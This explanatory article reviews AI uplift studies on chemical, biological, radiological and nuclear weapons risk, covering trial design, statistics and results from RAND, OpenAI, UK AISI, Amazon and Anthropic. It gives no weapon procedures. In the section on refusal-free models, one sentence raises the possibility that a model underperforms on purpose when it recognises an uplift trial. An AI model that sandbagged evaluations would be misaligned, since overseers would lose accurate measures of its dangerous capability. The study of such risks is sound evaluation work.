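# Do AI Models Help People Make Chemical, Biological, Radiological or Nuclear Weapons? The Mixed Results of Uplift Studies

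## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study measures how much an AI model changes people's performance on a task by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Since 2023, AI developers, government laboratories and independent researchers have used such studies to test whether large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The studies have reached different answers. Two papers published eight days apart in February 2026 studied novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field, who used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based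 tasks as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that LLMs had no significant effect on whether novices completed a series of tasks in a real laboratory.

Developers want this evidence because many have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards at stated levels of dangerous ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the biological thresholds in these frameworks mostly depend on whether a model would significantly enable a person or group to do harm. Governments have begun to rely on evaluations too. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite the EU AI Act and state laws in New York and California, and observe that most existing evaluation methods compare AI systems with each other and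 often do not adequately measure what the systems do for their users.

Uplift research concentrates on biology. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 uplift studies, of which six concerned biology and the rest covered software, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for its own focus on biology in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper, more standardised laboratory supplies have removed some of the material obstacles. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory contrast biology with nuclear weapons in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). States can hold back nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, whereas in biology a novice's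 main barrier is often skill, which an AI model might supply. The main exception to the focus on biology is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), in which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon tested 527 participants across all four CBRN domains.

### Uplift is a comparison

Gupta and colleagues define CBRN uplift as how much a model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out high-consequence misuse, relative to public tools alone. If a model explains something that a novice would have found in ten minutes of searching, the uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming. Uplift can also be negative, when a model misleads people. For that reason, Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026),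 a proposed set of standards, prefers the neutral "treatment effect", though "uplift" remains in use.

Developers routinely test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and the best models outscore specialists on several biology benchmarks. But benchmarks don't measure uplift, because they involve no human user and no comparison with a search engine. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap. Their expert raters judged some of the model-assisted plans to be of expert quality in all four domains, but material uplift appeared in only one. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, can prove that a model will give a dangerous answer. But it usually has no comparison group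 either, so it doesn't show how much that answer adds to what people could do without the model.

### The parts of a trial

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a model helps novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure. The team recruits 40 novices and gives them all the same task and the same amount of time. Twenty can use the model and the internet, and the other 20 can use only the internet. The team then counts how many in each group succeed. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

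Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use stand-ins, often students, and have to decide who counts as a novice. Hong and colleagues accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For three of their four domains, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a related subject but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it.

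The control group, the participants without the model, usually has ordinary internet access. Search engines now show AI summaries, so keeping AI out of that access takes some effort. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the laptops they handed out and on the network. Other teams choose a different comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that compared a new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3, because the developer wanted to judge marginal risk, the risk that releasing Beam would add to the models and tools already available. A finding of "no difference" in such a trial would not show how much more either model helps than a search engine does.

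The task has to be safe, so laboratory trials replace dangerous work with a harmless equivalent, which may differ from it in ways that matter. The team also chooses which outcome to measure, such as correct answers, an expert's rating of a plan, or a finished procedure. Careful teams register that choice before they collect data. A team that measures eight unrelated outcomes and chooses among them afterwards has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one "significant" result by luck. Instruments can measure some laboratory products, but plans have to be graded by specialists, who often disagree. In the Amazon study, four to six expert ratings went into each plan's score, and an extra rater was added whenever two scores were far apart.

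If participants could choose whether to use the model, the most enthusiastic AI users might also be the most capable, and researchers could not separate the model's effect from that of ability. Randomisation assigns access by chance, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. Alternatively, each participant can work both with and without AI, which cancels out differences in ability but lets practice carry over from one attempt to the next.

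Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which group. Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues warn that their expectations of AI may affect how they perform. Graders can be blinded, and they were in both the Amazon study and the laboratory trial of Hong and colleagues. All participants in the Beam study used some AI model, so the team could also keep them from knowing which one by replacing the models' names with aliases.

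### Models without refusals

Commercial models refuse to answer many questions about weapons, and researchers can learn little from a refusal about how much the model could have helped. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals. Anthropic removed the safeguards from Claude for its own trials to assess the technology's maximum capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum describes testing before mitigations are added as common practice for biological evaluations. Safeguards can fail, and developers need to know what a model can do without them to decide how strong to make them. However, such a trial may overstate how much the released product would help a member of the public. Studies also differ in which safeguards they keep. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen messages for dangerous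 content, while participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards in place.

A model may not show everything it can do even when its refusals are removed. Getting it to do so, through skilled prompting, tools or added software, is called elicitation, and in an uplift trial much of this falls to the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites researchers who had run such trials as saying that people with AI access often use it less than expected. Some teams respond by training participants; Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning the groups. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also raises the possibility that a model will underperform if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial, in which case a low result would reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack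 of ability. Either problem makes uplift look smaller than it would be for a skilled user.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose that in the imaginary trial one of the 20 control participants succeeds and five of the 20 with AI do, which is 5% against 25%. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. (The name comes from medicine, where the event being counted is usually an illness or a death.)

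Six successes in all are too few to estimate the effect precisely. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that are compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For this trial, a standard approximation puts it at roughly 0.6 to 39, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to an enormous benefit. If the team ran the trial with 200 people in each group and saw the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 2.6 to 9.6, and the team could rule out "no difference" with some confidence. Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. Only the larger trial's result would be significant, even though the success rates are the same in both.

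Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 25%, a team needs about 50 to 60 people per group; with 20 per group, it would miss the effect more than half the time. So "no significant effect" from a low-powered trial is weak evidence that the model does not help. Small samples can also show effects that aren't real. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that uplift estimates for successive Claude models came from small samples without confidence intervals, and that both an apparent climb towards a doubling and a later dip may be noise. Task difficulty also matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that if most of the control group can finish the task, the trial cannot show uplift even where it exists, because there is little room for improvement. If almost nobody can finish the task, there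 are too few successes to compare.

The risk ratio measures relative uplift. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. A rise from 5% to 25%, for example, is a risk ratio of 5 and an absolute uplift of 20 points. The two measures can rank the same results differently, as these invented cases show.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
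|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times | 0.4 points | 4 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 times | 20 points | 200 |
| 60% | 80% | 1.3 times | 20 points | 200 |

A developer that promised stronger safeguards at fivefold uplift would have to act on a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, which adds four successes per thousand attempts, but could ignore a rise from 60% to 80%, which adds 200. A rule that triggers at a rise of 20 percentage points would reverse both decisions. But the ratio shows what share of successes depends on AI, which the difference alone does not. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, blocking the model's help would prevent 200 of every 250 successes, which is a strong case for safeguards on the model. If AI raises it from 60% to 80%, the same safeguards would prevent 200 of every 800 successes, and preventing the other 600 would require other measures, such as controls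 on materials. A sensible policy should therefore consider the ratio, the difference and the starting rate.

Published studies measure uplift in different ways. Gupta and colleagues use an absolute standard, counting uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the rating scale. Some papers report an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure, rather than a risk ratio, which compares successes per attempt. The odds ratio is further from 1. If 5% of one group and 25% of the other succeed, the risk ratio is 5 and the odds ratio is 6.3. Zhang and colleagues give an odds-ratio interval for their fourfold figure, so it is not directly comparable with a risk ratio. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests checking any headline number by stating the finding in a single sentence that names the population,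 the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its interval, the comparison and the period. "AI makes novices four times better at biology" fails this check because it omits the kind of AI access, the interval, the comparison and the period.

### Knowing, planning and doing

Uplift on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Researchers have run trials in which people answer exam questions about a procedure, write a plan for it, or carry it out. Exam questions have known answers and are easy to grade. Writing a plan requires participants to put many steps together, but experts can only estimate whether the plan would work, because nobody is allowed to carry it out. Gupta and colleagues concede that such ratings are projections. Laboratory work gives a physical result but takes much more time and money. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest tasks,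 while Hong and colleagues kept a laboratory running for eight weeks.

Carrying out a plan in the laboratory depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual cues that show an experienced worker how a reaction is going, and the parts of a protocol that everyone in a laboratory follows but no document contains. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore separate knowledge-based uplift from what they call real uplift, a gain in what an untrained person can physically do. How much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back is disputed. If it is the main obstacle, and text conveys such knowledge badly, a model could greatly raise novices' exam scores while barely improving their success in the laboratory.

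*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that the two February papers do not conflict because one measured knowledge and reasoning and the other measured physical execution. That is plausible and fits both sets of numbers. But very few people in either group of the laboratory trial finished the whole series of tasks, so the trial could also have missed a real benefit.

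## Trials in which participants write plans

In January 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, each published a controlled trial in which people wrote plans or instructions for experts to score. Both cited a classroom exercise at MIT that had helped to start the debate. In that exercise, three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded that LLMs would make pandemic-capable pathogens accessible to people with little or no laboratory training. But no group attempted the task with a search engine alone, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have.

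### The 2024 trials

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, added the missing comparison. Twelve teams of three researchers each played a malicious group planning a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two LLMs available in summer 2023. RAND withheld the models' names so that readers would not judge particular products by single examples. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew LLMs well, so the participants weren't novices.

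Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, then met for two days to debate the highest and lowest scores and agree on final ones. Each plan received one score for biology and one for operations, and RAND combined them using a geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalises a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

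The internet-only teams scored 3.52 on average, and the teams with an LLM scored 3.30. If the LLMs had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7.

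The estimate was imprecise because the control group had only four teams. RAND's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of roughly one point. But a measured difference of one point would only just have been significant, so the trial would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the LLMs of the day. The low scores do show that nobody produced a workable plan, with or without AI, but the trial could rule out only a large effect of AI on the quality of the plans.

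Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third team was highly experienced with LLMs and had the best score, 5.24. Judging by the chat logs and the team's own account, it did well because it read published research diligently, not because of its skill with LLMs. Its score was also inflated, because only four experts graded the plan and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

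For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone and completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks around unrelated cases so that nobody could join the answers into a single plan. The sessions lasted up to five hours, and the typical participant finished in about three.

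Graders who did not know which answers came from GPT-4 users scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the necessary detail). The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness |
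|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Without refusals | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI also scored the answers for innovation, which was low in every group, and found that GPT-4 neither saved time nor made the tasks feel easier. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences were statistically significant. The gains in completeness may partly reflect writing habits, because LLMs produce long answers while people who search the web often leave out details they found. However, using GPT-4 was optional, and a few participants who had access never used it, which would make its effect look smaller.

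### A disputed correction

OpenAI's finding of no significant difference depended on its use of the Bonferroni correction. Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so the correction divides the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, in both experts and students. If all 50 comparisons counted, each would need a p-value below 0.001 to be significant. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction. It did not specify whether this held for the experts, the students or both.

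Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake and had hidden a real effect. He said it suits researchers who search through unrelated outcomes without a prior hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to getting tails on five coin flips in a row, which has a 1-in-32 chance. He also noted that 25 people per group is a small sample, and that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

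Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural outcome to test, and correcting for dozens of comparisons makes a modest effect very hard to detect. Some of his supporting arguments are weaker. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, and a few especially able people in the GPT-4 group could have raised its scores on every task. He also highlighted a task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, its users would still get at least four of those five high scores by chance about one time in six, and Marcus picked this task from the five after seeing the results. A main outcome registered in advance would have settled the argument, but OpenAI reported none.

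Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same score differences in both trials could have been statistically significant with more participants. OpenAI itself doubted that the usual standard for significance suits this kind of research. That standard mostly protects against false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real danger could do far more harm. Overall, the data suggest that GPT-4 probably improved experts' written answers a little. They don't show whether a gain of 0.88 points matters, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had established how large a gain would be dangerous.

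### Sceptics and their critics

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed these early studies and concluded that the LLMs then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. One reason was that no study comparing LLMs with the internet had found statistically significant uplift. The MIT exercise, the only one with an alarming result, did not include that comparison. They also criticized poor reporting, such as Anthropic's announcement of "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without the number of participants or full statistics.

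This part of the argument relies on trials that were too small to show that the models were safe. Peppin and colleagues also summarised all the internet comparisons as showing a non-significant increase in risk, which isn't quite accurate. RAND estimated a slight decrease, and Peppin and colleagues themselves described the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

Peppin and colleagues also argue that information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and they knew of no study that had linked help with information to success at these later stages. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own trial. Its researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Biological attacks have nevertheless been rare, which suggested to them that something other than information was holding attackers back.

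How reassuring this is depends on whom the AI helps. Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers could write a workable plan and that 1% of those could carry it out, so that 0.1% succeed overall. If AI doubles the first figure and leaves the second unchanged, 0.2% succeed. The risk is still low, but it has doubled despite the later obstacles. The relative increase would be smaller if the people who need AI to write a plan were also the least able to do the laboratory work, because a smaller share of the extra plans would succeed. Finding out would require following the same people from the plan to the laboratory, which neither RAND nor OpenAI did.

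Critics of the sceptical reading reply that the early trials tested weak models which often refused to help. RAND's records show that one of its two models did refuse many detailed questions. Most of the teams using it told RAND it was little help, and one "defaulted to using Google instead". But the teams using the other model, which answered more freely, scored lower. Some of them complained that it was slow and that they had to check its facts. Removing refusals would therefore not necessarily have raised the scores.

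In OpenAI's trial, the experts had the version without refusals, and their accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'. OpenAI suggested that this version might help explain why its results differed from RAND's. But the two groups are hard to compare because they also differed in knowledge. Experts asked more detailed questions and may have been better at spotting errors. OpenAI also warned against comparing the groups because its students were older and better educated than it had intended. It is also unclear how much more often the students met refusals. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', but an automated classifier, which also counted technical errors, flagged 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. A better test would give both versions to people with the same training.

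The complaint that the models were weak has held up better. RAND used LLMs from summer 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from June of that year, without web browsing or other tools, so both trials are now mainly of historical interest. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that newer models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They relied on examples of what models would provide and did not compare people with and without AI, so their paper is evidence of what the models could do but not of the size of any uplift.

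### Novices with newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported a controlled comparison with newer models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that non-experts who used leading models to write a virology laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with non-experts who used only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, well above 1, which would mean no difference. In a simple two-group comparison, an interval that narrow requires more than 250 scored protocols, though one person may have written several. The estimate is far more precise than any from the 2024 trials.

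The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, and the two are close only when success is rare. The same odds ratio can describe very different changes in the probability of success, depending on how often people succeed with the internet alone. Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* treated the figure as a ratio of probabilities when it described success as "almost five times more likely".

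| Success with internet only | Success with AI at 4.7 times the odds | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

If half of the internet group could already write a feasible protocol, AI would have increased the success rate by about two-thirds. If only 1% could, AI would have more than quadrupled the rate, but more than 95% of AI users would still have failed.

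Other tests by UK AISI help to explain why this result was so much stronger than the earlier ones. Models working on their own first produced feasible protocols in the institute's tests in late 2024, after RAND and OpenAI had published their studies. By late 2025, a model could write in seconds a detailed protocol that would take a human expert several hours. A novice with a 2023 model still had to assemble the plan from fragments and notice the mistakes, while one with a 2025 model might mainly have to ask for the protocol and avoid making it worse. If so, the trial measured the model's ability to write protocols at least as much as any improvement in the novices' understanding.

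The two results also came from different tasks. RAND's teams had to plan an entire attack, including its practical side, and all of their plans fell well short of being workable. UK AISI asked participants for a protocol for one kind of procedure. A newer model could help a lot with such a protocol and still leave serious gaps in a complete plan, so the jump from no clear effect to 4.7 times the odds can't be attributed to better models alone.

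*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, still cites the 2024 RAND and OpenAI trials as showing limited evidence of uplift over the internet. It compares them with the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks, and suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That difference can't explain why the 2024 trials found so little uplift, because their participants also worked only on paper or on a computer.

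### What a score can stand for

Grading a plan can show whether people found the necessary steps, put them in a sensible order and caught serious errors. A plan that lacks an essential step will fail if someone follows it exactly, but a plan with a high score may also fail for reasons its graders cannot see. Mouton and colleagues borrowed a comparison from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who likened the gap between planning an attack and carrying it out to the gap between planning to win an Olympic medal and winning one. The developer of Beam, whose trial also used written protocols, said that such a test leaves out tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials and equipment, and whether the protocol would work in practice.

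Scores for written plans can also understate what someone could eventually do. OpenAI's participants had one session, though only two of the 100 ran out of time, and RAND's teams had a fixed number of hours. A real group could work for much longer, try things out and correct its mistakes. A rejected plan that needs only one correction can also receive the same score as one that rests on a basic misunderstanding. RAND recognised this problem and suggested splitting its broad categories into finer ones. Walsh pointed out that in OpenAI's scheme, someone who missed an early step lost credit for later steps even if those were correct. That is reasonable for judging whether a procedure would work as written, but it can obscure how close a person came and how much a model contributed.

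Average scores can also mislead because an attack requires only one workable plan. Slightly improving many hopeless plans would raise the average without adding much danger, while turning a single good plan into an excellent one would barely change it. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. On most tasks, OpenAI found that too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful analysis.

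UK AISI went further than the 2024 trials in checking its scores. It rated AI-generated protocols on a 10-point scale, on which anything below 5 lacked at least one essential component, and then tested a selection of them in a laboratory. These tests give more reason to believe that a protocol rated "feasible" would work. However, they did not measure whether the people who had asked for the protocols could carry them out, and a novice may be unable to follow even a sound protocol.

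## Trials run by developers before release

Developers can test a model before anyone outside the company has used it. Some publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. The system cards for Claude models describe biological uplift trials from early 2025 to mid-2026, so readers can follow one company's results across several generations of model. The tasks, participants and grading all changed over that period, which makes the trend harder to interpret than the individual results.

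### Planning trials in 2025

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and others came from Sepal, an outside firm. The control groups had basic internet access. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, but nobody advised them on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that gave marks for individual steps.

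In May 2025, Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Each group had 8 to 10 outside participants, who worked for up to two days. Deloitte again graded the plans.

| Model | Participants | Average score without Claude | Average score with Claude | Uplift factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sepal recruits | 24% | 50% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | about 2.1 |
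| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside recruits | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Outside recruits | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

The uplift factor here is one average score divided by another, so it does not compare success rates as a risk ratio would. If success means a plan without a critical error, nobody succeeded in either round, with or without Claude. One Anthropic employee scored 91% in the first round, but even the best plan written with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

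Claude 3.7 also helped some people much more than others. Scores varied by about 9 percentage points around the average in the control groups and by 20 or 21 in the groups with Claude. An average gain of 26 or 30 points therefore understates how much the model helped its most successful users.

The factors in the table are not all comparable because Deloitte updated its grading rubric between the two rounds. This change alone lowered the factor for Claude 3.7 by about a quarter, from about 2.1 to 1.53. On the updated rubric, the factor was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, a steeper rise than first appears from the published figures.

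Anthropic had judged that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but the company considered it too close to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. If the margins of 13 points that Anthropic reported for both groups are standard deviations, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. If the margins are themselves 95% intervals, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4. In either case, the results cannot distinguish a factor of 2.5 from one of 2.8, which supports the company's caution.

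No result could have reached the upper line, a factor of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have produced a factor of only 4. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. That was attainable only if it meant an average score of 80%, the level Anthropic had registered in advance for Claude 3.7, because a gain of 80 percentage points was impossible from a starting point of 25%.

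### Protocols written by trained biologists

Anthropic also gave a narrower and more technical task to people with more training. PhD-level biologists without a background in weapons or defence wrote a complete laboratory protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic published results for three models, including Opus 4.5, released the previous November, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview added results for a fourth model in April.

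| Model that participants used | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

The number of failures roughly halved from the first model to the last, but not steadily. People using Opus 4.6 scored an average of 52% on the full rubric, compared with 61% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and 50% for Opus 4. Anthropic suggested that the number of days might explain some of the differences, but the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 groups both had 16 hours of working time. The extra day gave people more time between sessions but no more time on the task. With ten people in each group, chance could also explain the lower score with Opus 4.6 and part of the later improvement with Mythos Preview, although the Mythos Preview group had the same number of days as the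 Opus 4.6 group.

The April results came from 12 people with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6 and 6 with only the internet. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview group's protocols as better on average than the Opus 4.6 group's and "significantly better" than the control group's. The card's text gives the average number of failures for both groups with a model but not for the control group, so readers cannot calculate the size of the uplift from it. No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, the same as the best from the Opus 4.6 group, and all but two participants had at least four.

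Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with software tools and no human partner. The resulting protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those of the biologists who used the model, and each ranked at or above the middle of the human group. So a typical biologist in this trial, despite having a PhD, does not seem to have improved on what the model could write alone. If that holds for other tasks, such trials mostly measure the model's ability, and the choice of participants matters less than in 2024.

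### A stricter standard

Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 critical failures in this trial, a quarter of the 18, would be an important sign of growing ability. With Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, a tenth, because it believed this better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old standard but was well above the new threshold.

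Anthropic had a sound reason to make its warning threshold harder to reach, although doing so shortly before a model would have reached the old one invites suspicion. A group could meet the old standard and still almost never write a protocol that worked as written. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, only about 0.6% of protocols would have none at an average of 4.5 failures, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes tend to cluster. The timing is less suspicious because Anthropic announced the change with Opus 4.6, which met neither standard, two months before it published the Mythos Preview result, but outsiders cannot know what it then expected of its next model.

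The old threshold of 4.5 fatal errors was arguably worth keeping alongside the new one. A person who cuts the fatal errors in a protocol from eight to four still has a protocol that fails, but could correct the rest with time, a knowledgeable friend or a better model next year. A warning at 4.5 would have come earlier and left more time to prepare safeguards. Reporting results against both thresholds would have kept that early warning without treating it as proof of danger.

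### Scenario trials

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked ten PhD-level biologists to spend up to 16 hours planning a hypothetical biological catastrophe with the model's help. Several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders found it credibly executable and substantially improved by the model, and if the results also stood out from those of earlier models. No plan qualified, and all had critical shortcomings. Graders noted that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Experts, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model multiplies existing ability.

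Two months later, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled LLM user. This was close to the mix RAND had wanted for its teams, and it was more likely to reveal what the model could do than a lone biologist using it would be. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps when stress-tested.

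Anthropic called both exercises uplift trials but described no control group, working without the model, in either. In both, outside experts judged how much the model had contributed, and the Mythos 5 teams also reported their own impressions. Such impressions can overstate the benefit. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview separately thought that it helped most where the user knew least, and one of them cautioned that people may not notice mistakes outside their own field. A team without a specialist might therefore report a large benefit from advice that a specialist would reject. A control group would have helped to separate real improvement from this effect, and it was evidently practical, because Anthropic's chemical trial for Mythos 5 had one.

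Even without a control group, a trial in which every plan fails gives some reassurance, since any uplift was too small to produce a success. But if people with Mythos Preview could write a sound plan 26% of the time, all ten attempts would still fail in about one trial in 20. With only five teams, the chance of every team failing would be the same at a success rate of 45%. The trials therefore show that success was not routine, but they are too small to show that it was rare.

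### The plant-science exercise

A 2026 Anthropic trial tested a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the strategies, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

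Anthropic inferred that Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". It called the exercise the strongest single piece of evidence that the model might approach CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold. A defensive task lets researchers test original scientific work at a high level without asking anyone to design a weapon, and lets them publish more about what happened.

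However, all six teams had the model, so the exercise does not measure uplift over a control group. Suppose specialists and generalists both scored about 80 with the model. If the specialists would have scored 70 without it and the generalists 30, the model closed a large gap. If both would have scored 50, there was no gap to close, perhaps because 16 hours was too short for deep expertise to show. The observed ranking is consistent with both cases, and Anthropic would have needed specialist and generalist teams without the model to distinguish them.

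The result could also be due to chance. If all six teams were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. That is consistent with Anthropic's view that the model made them equal, but a trial with three teams of each kind is too small to rule out that specialists still had an advantage. Differences between the LLM experts could have mattered too, since each biologist worked with one, and a skilled partner may have helped a team more than a specialist's knowledge did.

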